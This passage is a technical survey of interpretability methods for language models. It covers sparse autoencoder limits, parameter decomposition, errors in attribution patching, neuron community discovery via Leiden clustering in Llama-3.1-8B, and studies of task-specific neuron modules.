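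Extra features don't always divide a concept in a meaningful way. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied an attention head that helps a model complete a sentence with the right name. The autoencoders split one property with only two possible values into ten or more features. Each feature responded to a small subset of the examples and had no clear meaning. The splits were more similar across training datasets than expected by chance, which suggests that overfitting was not the only cause.

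A larger dictionary may also add unrelated features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used astronomy papers to compare dictionaries of three sizes, all of which had a feature for luminous blue variables, a type of star. The nearest additional features in the largest dictionary were for a cosmological model and a type of galaxy, which had little to do with the star or with each other.

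Splitting changes attribution scores as well. Suppose a "scientist" feature has a score of 0.6 on every prompt about a scientist. If a larger dictionary replaces it with ten features for particular scientists, each scoring 0.6 on only a tenth of the prompts, their average scores are 0.06. An analyst who keeps features with average scores above 0.1 would keep the single feature but discard all ten replacements, although the network has not changed. Researchers reporting a result about features therefore need to state the dictionary's size, and the result is more convincing if it holds for several sizes.

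### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for now. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether sparse autoencoder features helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. They compared the features with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activations using weights learned from labelled examples. The sparse autoencoders did worse than the probes, which worked very well and needed little compute.

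The decision also drew on parallel work. At least one team member gave weight to failed attempts at other tasks, such as making a model unlearn information, and to defects in the features, including missing concepts.

Other results are consistent with this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple baselines could match sparse autoencoders at several practical tasks, such as identifying spurious correlations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

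The comparison with probes mostly applies to monitoring for a known concept. A probe needs labelled examples of harmful intent, so someone must already have thought to look for it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it could still reveal an unexpected concept. But the 9% result is a problem for this use too, because a dictionary that lacks most of the true features could easily lack the important one.

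### Weight components

Neurons, heads and features all describe activations, which exist only when the network runs on an input. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. Each rank-one matrix takes the input vector's component along one direction and outputs a proportional amount of another direction.

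There are many ways to split a matrix like this, so they look for one in which the network needs as few pieces as possible on any given input. Training works as follows:

1. A small network for each piece predicts its importance on the current input, from 0 to 1.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0.2 might shrink to anywhere between 20% and 100% of its original size.
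3. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions so that the altered network still gives the original output.
4. A penalty pushes the predicted importances towards zero, and another term makes the pieces add up to the original weights.

The method can therefore assign a piece low importance only if shrinking that piece, along with many others, by random amounts leaves the output largely unchanged. The researchers chose this approach partly because an earlier method used gradient-based attribution, which often estimates causal importance poorly.

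The earlier method also needed a lot of memory, because each of its components was as large as the whole network. For a 4,096 by 14,336 MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-one piece takes 18,432 numbers instead of about 59 million. But later versions use more pieces than the matrix's larger dimension, so the pieces for this matrix would still take at least 4.5 times as much storage as the matrix itself.

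Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the correct mechanisms in toy models where they knew the answer. Each piece lies within one layer, so a mechanism that spans several layers appears as several pieces, which someone then has to group. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the approach to small transformers, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applied a version called VPD to language models. VPD uses both random reductions and adversarial ones chosen to disrupt the output. This is a stricter test, since random reductions may rarely hit the combination of pieces that does the most harm. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes VPD as the state of the art but proposes a variant that scales better, so the compute required remains an obstacle for the largest models.

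### When attribution scores are wrong

An attribution score relies on the gradient at one point, and the gradient may be very different elsewhere. Suppose the output depends on an activation h through

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − h)

The output y equals h when h is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 when h is larger. At h = 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution score is 2 × 0 = 0. But setting h to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, so the component is responsible for the entire output even though its score is 0.

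Attribution patching can also overestimate an effect. At h = 0 the gradient is 1, so the method predicts that raising h to 2 will increase y by 2, but the true increase is 1.

RelP would not fix the zero score, because it keeps the function max(0, 1 − h) switched off, as it is at h = 2. Integrated gradients would fix it, because the average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, and 2 × ½ gives the correct effect of 1. So although RelP ranked neurons better in Arora and colleagues' experiments, it can still fail where integrated gradients, the older method, succeeds. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction for curvature, but a curvature term calculated at h = 2 would also be zero, since the function is flat there.

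Attention weights have a similar problem. They come from a formula that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small weight α becomes large only once its score rises by about ln(1/α), which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. An increase of that size raises the weight to 0.5, but extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point gives only about 0.008.

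Attribution patching can make large errors in real models. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, an older language model. The errors on one set of prompts also predicted those on another, so measuring a few components exactly could correct much of the error. Other models may behave differently. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and exact effects in models that control robots. In one of these models, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changes to directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but exact patching gave a negative effect. Excluding these cases, the correlation between the two methods was still only about 0.10.

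Attribution scores are useful for deciding which components to test, but showing that a component causes an effect requires ablating it directly. Ablating each of 200 shortlisted neurons on each of 300 prompts takes 60,000 runs, which is feasible. Direct tests are especially important when the ablation would change an activation a lot, when attention weights are close to 0 or 1, or when attribution methods give conflicting results.

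A claim that the other components don't matter also needs a test, because a component that matters can get a low score where the function is flat. Testing them one at a time would require the computation that scoring was meant to avoid, but the analyst can ablate all of them together, as Arora and colleagues did. If the output changes, the analyst can repeatedly halve the set, each time keeping the half whose ablation causes the change. If a single neuron is responsible, this finds it among 459,000 in about 19 steps.

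Joint ablation can also detect components that substitute for each other. Suppose h in the example is the sum of two neurons' activations, each equal to 1. Removing either neuron leaves h at 1 and y unchanged, so both look irrelevant when tested separately, but removing both lowers y to 0.

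## Finding groups without naming a task in advance

An analyst who starts from a known task, such as addition, can only find groups for tasks that someone has thought of. The alternative is to record which components matter on a very large number of ordinary inputs, and look for components that keep turning up together. The search has five steps:

1. Score the components on many inputs.
2. Link components that are important on the same inputs.
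3. Correct the links for how often each component is important anyway.
4. Divide the resulting graph into groups.
5. Test each group by intervening on it in the running network.

Shilov and colleagues call their version of this search "neuron community discovery". They applied it to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, using ten million prompts.

### Scoring and linking neurons

Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. The researchers added about 500,000 more from sources such as computer code, quiz questions and foreign-language text, where they expected small groups of neurons to handle certain behaviours. The search therefore involved some assumptions about tasks.

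For each prompt, they computed every neuron's attribution score (activation × gradient) at the last token, using the log probability of the model's most likely next token as the output. They kept the five neurons with the largest absolute scores in each layer, except in the last two of the 32 layers, where importance seemed to be spread over more neurons. This gave 150 neurons per prompt, out of about 430,000.

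The choice of score made a large difference. In a smaller run with one million prompts, groups based on activation × gradient explained 9.9% of held-out prompts, compared with 6.3% for groups based on the gradient alone and 2.7% for groups based on the activation alone. The meaning of "explained" is discussed below.

The scores still miss some neurons that matter. Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that carry out addition. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in that layer by their average score on addition prompts, only 17 of the 28 were in the top 40. For questions about weekdays, 14 of the 15 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified were in the top 40.

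The researchers next built a graph in which each node is a neuron. For each pair of neurons, they counted the prompts for which both appeared on the list.

### Correcting for popularity

Raw counts favour neurons that are important on many prompts. Suppose one neuron makes the list on 5% of 10,000 prompts and another on 4%. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both make the list on a given prompt is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, so we expect 20 joint appearances. Under a simple binomial model, which treats the prompts as independent trials, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 4.5. If the neurons actually appear together 60 times, the count has a z-score of about 9, meaning it is about 9 standard deviations above the expected value.

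Two neurons that each make the list on half of the prompts should appear together 2,500 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 43. If the actual count is 2,560, the z-score is only about 1.4, although this pair appears together more than forty times as often as the first pair.

Shilov and colleagues link two neurons only if their z-score is at least 8 and they appear together at least five times, and they use the z-score as the link's weight. The threshold needs to be high because the neurons in 30 layers form about 92 billion pairs. If all of them were unrelated and the counts followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 2 would produce about two billion false links.

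The minimum count guards against coincidences between rare neurons. If two neurons each make the list on only 100 of ten million prompts, the expected number of joint appearances is 0.001, so a single joint appearance would give a z-score of about 32.

A z-score measures how confident we can be that two neurons are related, not how strongly. With ten million prompts, two neurons that each make the list on 10% of them reach a z-score of 8 if they appear together just 2.5% more often than chance predicts. Some links in the graph may therefore represent weak relationships, which is one reason to test the groups afterwards.

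### Dividing the graph and choosing its resolution

To divide a graph into groups, an analyst can give each possible division a score and search for the division with the highest one. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed the score that Shilov and colleagues use, the constant Potts model. Each group earns a point for every link inside it and loses γ points for every pair of nodes inside it, linked or not:

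score = sum over groups of (internal links − γ × internal pairs)

The number γ is the resolution parameter. Its effect shows in a graph with six nodes and seven links, made of two triangles joined by a single link. If all six nodes form one group, the group contains 7 links and 15 pairs of nodes, so the score is 7 − 15γ. If each triangle is its own group, each group has 3 links and 3 pairs, so the total score is 6 − 6γ. If each node is its own group, there are no links or pairs within groups, so the score is 0.

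| γ | One group | Two triangles | Six single nodes | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.25 | 5.7 | 0 | one group |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 | two triangles |
| 1.5 | −15.5 | −3 | 0 | six single nodes |

Two groups score higher than one when 6 − 6γ is greater than 7 − 15γ, that is, when γ exceeds 1/9. They score higher than six single nodes as long as γ is below 1. The value 1/9 is the density of links between the triangles, since one of the nine possible links exists. In general, γ sets the minimum density for a group, so the analyst's choice of γ determines whether the search returns a few large groups or many small ones.

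When links have weights, the score adds up the weights instead of counting the links. Shilov and colleagues used values of γ from 32 to 1,024, which are high because the weights are z-scores. A group of six neurons has 15 pairs, so at γ = 256 its z-scores must add up to more than 3,840 for the group to score higher than six separate neurons. These values of γ don't apply to a dataset of another size, because z-scores grow with the square root of the number of prompts if the proportions stay the same. A hundredth as many prompts would give z-scores a tenth as large.

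An older score, modularity, compares the number of links inside a group with the number expected if the same nodes were connected at random. Traag and colleagues show its main weakness with a ring of triangles, each joined to the next by a single link. With up to eight triangles, standard modularity keeps them separate. With more than eight, the score is higher when neighbouring triangles are merged, even though the triangles themselves haven't changed. The constant Potts model merges them only when γ is below 1/9, however long the ring is. In a graph of hundreds of thousands of neurons, modularity could easily merge a group of six into a larger one.

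The constant Potts model still needs a value for γ. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2008), in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, studied a related score and knew of no principle for choosing its resolution in advance. They also doubted that any single setting can find all the groups in a graph when the groups differ widely in size. To avoid relying on a single value, Shilov and colleagues divided the graph at six values of γ (32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024) and pooled the results. The best single value, 256, gave groups that explained 5.7% of held-out prompts, while the pooled groups explained 10.3%. Adding eight more values barely raised this figure.

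Six nodes can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and the number grows so quickly that no computer could check every division of a graph with hundreds of thousands of nodes. Programs instead search for a good division by moving nodes one at a time. The popular Louvain algorithm puts each node in its own group, then moves nodes to neighbouring groups whenever this raises the score. When no more moves help, it collapses each group into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

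Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a serious flaw in this procedure. A node that connects two halves of a group may move to another group, leaving the halves with no link between them. Once the algorithm has collapsed the group, it can no longer separate them. In their experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected. In a graph of neurons, such a group could combine two unrelated mechanisms, and ablating it would mix their effects. The paper's replacement, the Leiden algorithm, splits each group into well-connected parts before collapsing them, and guarantees that every group is connected. Shilov and colleagues used Leiden and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

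### Testing necessity and sufficiency

So far, the only evidence for the groups is that their members tend to appear together. To find out whether the groups have an effect as units, Shilov and colleagues ran three tests on held-out prompts. Each test sets certain activations at the last token to zero and measures the KL divergence between the original next-token distribution and the new one.

| Test | What they set to zero | Required KL divergence |
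|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | the group's neurons in the chosen layers | at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | all MLP neurons in those layers | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all MLP neurons in those layers except the group | at most 0.2 |

In the last two tests, the researchers left 17 "always on" neurons running. These neurons made the list on more than 20% of all prompts, so they probably do something general. The researchers also removed them from the groups.

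If the original model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that token has lost about half its probability, and a divergence of 0.2 means it has lost about 18%.

A group has to pass all three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers, because each test alone is too easy to pass in some situations. If the chosen layers hardly matter for a prompt, almost any group passes the sufficiency test, and the layer necessity test rules out those cases. If two groups can each do the whole job, both are sufficient but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other in place. A group can also be necessary without being sufficient, if it does one part of a job that also needs other neurons in the same layers.

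Zero ablation makes the sufficiency test stricter, because a group has to preserve the prediction even though tens of thousands of other neurons may have unusual values. But it makes the two necessity tests easier to pass, so mean ablation would be a useful check on them.

### Six neurons that promote vowels after "an"

A search that was not set up to look for articles found a group of six neurons that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an", with one neuron each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The larger group containing these neurons passed the tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

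This shows that the group is specific to "an", but it could still be inactive on most prompts that end in "an". The researchers then took 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and another four that are always on, out of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave a median of 0.053. The group therefore counts as a module for this function.

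On one prompt, "Diagnostic services play an", the ablation changed the model's top prediction from "essential", which had a probability of 0.75, to "crucial". The ablation had little effect on a small share of the prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model presumably has other ways to predict the word.

Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing, although this is a weak control because most neurons have little effect on any one prompt. Removing all the neurons in the six layers except the four always-on ones caused a median divergence of 3.15, less than removing the six neurons alone. This may be because other neurons in these layers favour common words regardless of their first letter, and the six neurons counteract them.

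### Redundancy within groups

Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests and tried all 64 combinations of its six neurons. For each combination, they set all other MLP neurons in the six layers to zero, except the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
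| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it, with a divergence of about 0.2 when only those two are left. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. An analyst who ablated the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered.

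Some groups are less robust. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 copies names from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model continues "should check the" with "Delta", but without these neurons it predicts "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised this group's mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Disabling one neuron would therefore disrupt copying on such prompts, while disabling the vowel preference would require removing several.

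Some groups make a particular word less likely, such as two neurons in layer 29 that suppress "fraction". On a prompt ending in "we could conceivably give", removing these neurons raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74.

### How much the groups explain

For 10.3% of held-out prompts, at least one group passed all three tests. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", but the explanation is partial, because a prompt counts even if the group accounts for what the MLP neurons contribute in only one layer. The share falls to 8.7% if a single group must do this for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups with at most 16 neurons explain 6.7% of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on the largest groups.

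The attention heads and all the other layers keep running during the tests. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the six neurons explain why the next word starts with a vowel. The choice of "essential" over "apple" probably comes mostly from parts of the network that the tests don't change. The 10.3% is therefore the share of prompts that the groups partly explain, and the groups must explain a much smaller share of the model's computation.

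Some prompts would pass by chance because each has many opportunities to do so. There are thousands of groups, and the researchers tried each group on every run of consecutive layers in its list, which makes 21 possibilities for a group that spans six layers. To estimate how many prompts would pass by chance, they swapped neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers and the number of times each neuron appeared. In the smaller run, the shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

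A shuffled group could pass because it contains one very influential neuron, such as the one in layer 23 that copying depends on. One success on one prompt is therefore weak evidence for a group, and success on 20,000 prompts, nearly all ending in the same word, is stronger evidence.

A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by function, namely those found at γ = 256 that had passed the tests on at least ten held-out prompts. According to its labels, some of which may be wrong, 42% of these groups complete common phrases such as "each other", and 20% adjust the probability of particular words, for example by suppressing them. Grammar accounts for only 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explain. Recalling facts, copying and calculating together account for 3.7% of the groups and 2.9% of these prompts. Most of the sorted groups concern how to continue a phrase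 correctly, and very few concern what is ordinarily called reasoning.

### What the search misses

Part of this imbalance may come from the method, because Shilov and colleagues scored and ablated neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they occur, and others may combine the results at the equals sign. The search can find only the neurons that act at the equals sign. In "She ate an", it would miss neurons that act at "ate", even if predicting "apple" depends on them.

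Frequent behaviours are also easier to find, because the neurons involved have more chances to appear together. A mechanism that the model uses on one prompt in ten million might never reach the minimum count of five. This is a problem for anyone studying rare and dangerous behaviour, unless they add prompts that bring it out. The search results depend on the choice of prompts, so not finding a group for some behaviour doesn't show that none exists.

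Another limitation is that each division puts every neuron in exactly one group, although a polysemantic neuron may well belong to several. Suppose the two triangles share a node instead of being joined by a link, giving a graph with five nodes and six links. Putting all five nodes in one group scores 6 − 10γ. Keeping one triangle whole and grouping the other two nodes as a pair scores 4 − 4γ, which is the better division when γ is between 1/3 and 1. No value of γ gives both triangles. The pair may then fail the tests because it lacks the shared neuron. Pooling the results from several values of γ helps only if the shared neuron is placed in different groups at different values. Shilov and colleagues suggest letting groups overlap in future versions.

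### Clustering by weights

Earlier searches used other kinds of links. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) linked neurons in neighbouring layers of image classifiers by the absolute size of the weight between them, so they did not need to run any inputs through the networks. They then divided each network into 12 groups with spectral clustering, a method that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links.

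They judged a division by its normalised cut. For each group, they divided the weight of the links leaving the group by the total weight of its nodes' links, counting internal links twice, and then added up the results. In the two joined triangles, each triangle has a total of 7, of which 1 leads outside, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Untrained networks with four hidden layers had values between 10.2 and 10.4 for 12 groups, so on average about 86% of each group's weight led outside.

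Training usually lowered the normalised cut, but any uneven set of weights makes some clustering possible. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, divided more cleanly than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were mixed and depended on how the networks had been trained. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", a caveat that still seems right.

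Weights alone are a poor guide to a transformer because the residual stream connects almost every component to every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied transcoder features and found that two features can have a large weight between them without ever being active on the same input, so the weight never affects what the model does. When they adjusted the weights for how often the features were active together, many more of the strongest connections made sense.

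### Clustering by co-activation

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped features only by how often they were active together. They used about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b and counted two features as active together if both were active within the same 256 tokens. When they divided the features into two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered ordinary English. With three groups, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

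They tried several measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data, worked best. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts, phi is about 0.09 for the pair with 60 joint appearances and 0.02 for the pair with 2,560. With ten million prompts and the same proportions, the first pair's z-score would rise from 9 to about 280, while phi would stay at 0.09. Phi is therefore a better measure of the strength of a relationship than the z-score, but it doesn't show whether a few joint appearances were a coincidence.

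Li and colleagues also found that features in the same group tend to point in similar directions. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. This rules out chance, but a z-score doesn't measure how close the agreement is. They did not ablate the groups, so they haven't shown that the groups are modules. A group of thousands of features that are active on code is also far too broad to explain any single prediction.

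*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) later combined co-activation with interventions. It linked features across layers, after discarding those that were active too often (an activation density above 1%). When the researchers ablated the resulting groups, in most cases only a few had a large effect, so features that are active together are not necessarily important.

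Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, also tested groups by switching them off, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Switching off one first-layer group cut accuracy on the digit 3 by about 33 percentage points, but it also affected the digits 1 and 2. This kind of test shows whether a group is necessary for a task, but can't by itself show whether the group has one function or several.

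### Feature groups in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also grouped features by hand, one prompt at a time. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features active on the prompt and whose links show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Even after they removed the less important parts, the graph often had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so they merged features with similar roles into "supernodes".

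One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one unit because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three have positive links to the same later features. In a text about digital cameras, their differences might matter, and the grouping could be wrong.

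The researchers test a supernode by reversing the sign of its features' activations and checking whether the rest of the graph responds as predicted. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode weakened a later supernode that promotes "DA", as expected.

These groups can include features at any position in the text, which neuron community discovery can't do. But each grouping applies to one prompt and depends on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their directions or their links, but no automated method could produce all the groupings they needed. One reason is that some features belong together because similar things activate them, and others because they promote similar things.

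*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that a researcher can take one to two hours to annotate one graph fully. The paper uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. The model writes a short description of each feature from examples of text that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups, with the prompt included as context. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one.

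The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. Another language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups (when the pipeline sorted the 50 most influential features), 67% for the human groups and 22% for random ones. This comparison favours the automatic groups, because the test measures how similar the descriptions are, and the pipeline used those descriptions to form the groups. A person might put two features together because they have the same effect on the output, even if their descriptions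 have little in common. The pipeline ignores the links between features, and on arithmetic problems its labels were too coarse to capture the steps that earlier studies had found.

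## Finding modules from known tasks

Very few of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found had to do with reasoning. A researcher who wants to know how a model does arithmetic, or works out what someone believes, can instead start from those tasks:

1. Choose the tasks, with several for each ability.
2. For each task, write pairs of inputs that differ in one respect.
3. Score the components on the pairs and keep the highest-scoring ones for each task.
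4. Measure how much the sets for different tasks overlap.
5. Ablate one task's components and measure the model's accuracy on the other tasks.

If two tasks rely on the same module, their sets should overlap, and removing one task's set should harm the other task.

### Localisers

The idea comes from neuroscience. To find the brain areas that process language, researchers compare people's brain activity when they read sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. They call such a comparison a localiser.

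AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this localiser to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably larger for sentences. Each unit was one entry of the residual stream after a layer, and Llama-3-8B has 131,072 of them. When they ablated the selected units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they ablated the same number of random units instead, it still produced the usual ending, "jumps over the lazy dog".

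Scores on language tests fell sharply in all ten models. But a model that produces gibberish would fail almost any test, so the result doesn't show that the units serve only language.

In only three of the ten models, ablating the units that a reasoning localiser selected harmed performance on difficult mathematics problems more than ablating random units did. For questions about other people's false beliefs, the localiser worked in four models.

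A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more negative results. It tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find the relevant units, it compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic, and on stories about false beliefs and stories about misleading photographs. Ablating the most active units did no more damage than ablating random ones, and on one mathematics test, ablating the least active units did significantly more damage. Ablating the units from the arithmetic comparison also harmed performance on false-belief questions more than ablating the units from the false-belief comparison did.

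One likely reason is that a difference in activation doesn't show that a unit affects the output. Comparing two sets of examples also hides any activity they share, so a unit that adds digits in both easy and hard sums would show no difference. Jamaa and colleagues add that their examples were narrow, since the arithmetic covered only addition and subtraction.

### Minimal pairs for 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, dealt with the first of these problems by scoring neurons with attribution patching (activation difference × gradient). They studied the MLP neurons of six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover four domains:

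| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys on the table" / "The key on the table" | are / is |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | "132 - 129 =" / "130 - 129 =" | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | a flashlight pointed at charcoal / at a steel blade | absorbs / reflects |
| Social reasoning | 9 | "Ali just won the competition" / "Ali just lost the competition" | joyful / sad |

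The researchers used only pairs for which the model got both answers right, and left out any task where the model did so on fewer than 60% of the pairs. They scored each neuron at the last token before the answer and summed its scores over all pairs. For each task they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, which came to 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

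The method finds neurons whose activations differ between two problems, so these sets do not contain everything a task needs. Suppose a neuron responds to subtraction and has an activation of 5 on both "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". Its score is zero because its activation does not change, even if the model could not subtract without it.

### Overlap and its chance level

Han and colleagues compared pairs of sets using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. According to the supplement, these are plain Jaccard values, and the researchers rescaled the overlaps only for a diagram.

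The chance level is much lower than either figure. In a model with a million neurons, two task sets of 1,000 neurons each would share one neuron on average if they were picked independently at random. With one shared neuron, the two sets would contain 1,999 different neurons, giving a Jaccard index of 1/1,999, or about 0.05%.

With sets of this size, an overlap of 3.0% means about 58 shared neurons, and 12.9% means about 229. The researchers can therefore correctly describe the sets for different domains as largely distinct, since about 94% of each set is absent from the other, but these sets still share about 60 times as many neurons as chance predicts. Even two tasks from the same domain share less than a quarter of their neurons, so the tasks in a domain do not all use the same set.

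This chance level assumes that every neuron is equally likely to make the list. But some neurons matter on almost any input, such as the 17 "always on" neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama. If the lists for all 46 tasks were random samples from the same 1.7% of the network, the expected overlap would be 3.0%. The overlap between domains could therefore come from neurons with a general role rather than from shared reasoning. The gap between 12.9% and 3.0% is better evidence of specialisation than the gap between either figure and 0.05%.

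That difference depends on how many neurons the analyst keeps:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across domains at the strictest threshold, but only 1.4 times at the loosest. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but subtracting the chance level from both figures in the last row raises the ratio only to about 1.5. The specialisation is therefore concentrated in the highest-scoring neurons.

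### Removing one task's neurons

Han and colleagues then tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. They ran the model on one task while replacing the activations of the other task's top neurons with their activations on the alternative input. For example, on "132 - 129 =" those neurons would take their values from "130 - 129 =". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

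| Domain of the replaced neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The language neurons are the most specific. The evidence here is stronger than with the localiser because the models could still do the other tasks. For social reasoning, the difference was not statistically significant.

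The average of 25.9 mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also near-duplicates, such as addition and subtraction written in digits and the same problems written in words, so we should expect them to share neurons.

The size of the losses also depends on the replacement values, which push the model towards a particular wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers repeated the test with mean ablation, which adds no misleading information. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses across domains were at most 1 point, so they were still smaller than losses within a domain, but the model could solve most of the problems without what these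 neurons normally contribute. The ablations show that a task's neurons matter more for related tasks than for unrelated ones, but they don't test whether the neurons are sufficient for any task.

### Prompts or computation?

Han and colleagues also checked whether the four domains would emerge from the overlaps alone. They gave a clustering algorithm the overlap between each pair of tasks and had it form four clusters. The clusters matched the intended domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means only chance agreement. This supports where the researchers drew the boundaries, but not the claim that there are exactly four domains, because they fixed the number of clusters in advance.

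The clusters might simply reflect vocabulary, since physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. To test this, the researchers clustered the tasks by prompt similarity. They tried four similarity measures, and the best one, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, reached only 0.39. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity could explain, although this effect was smallest when the researchers controlled for sentence meaning.

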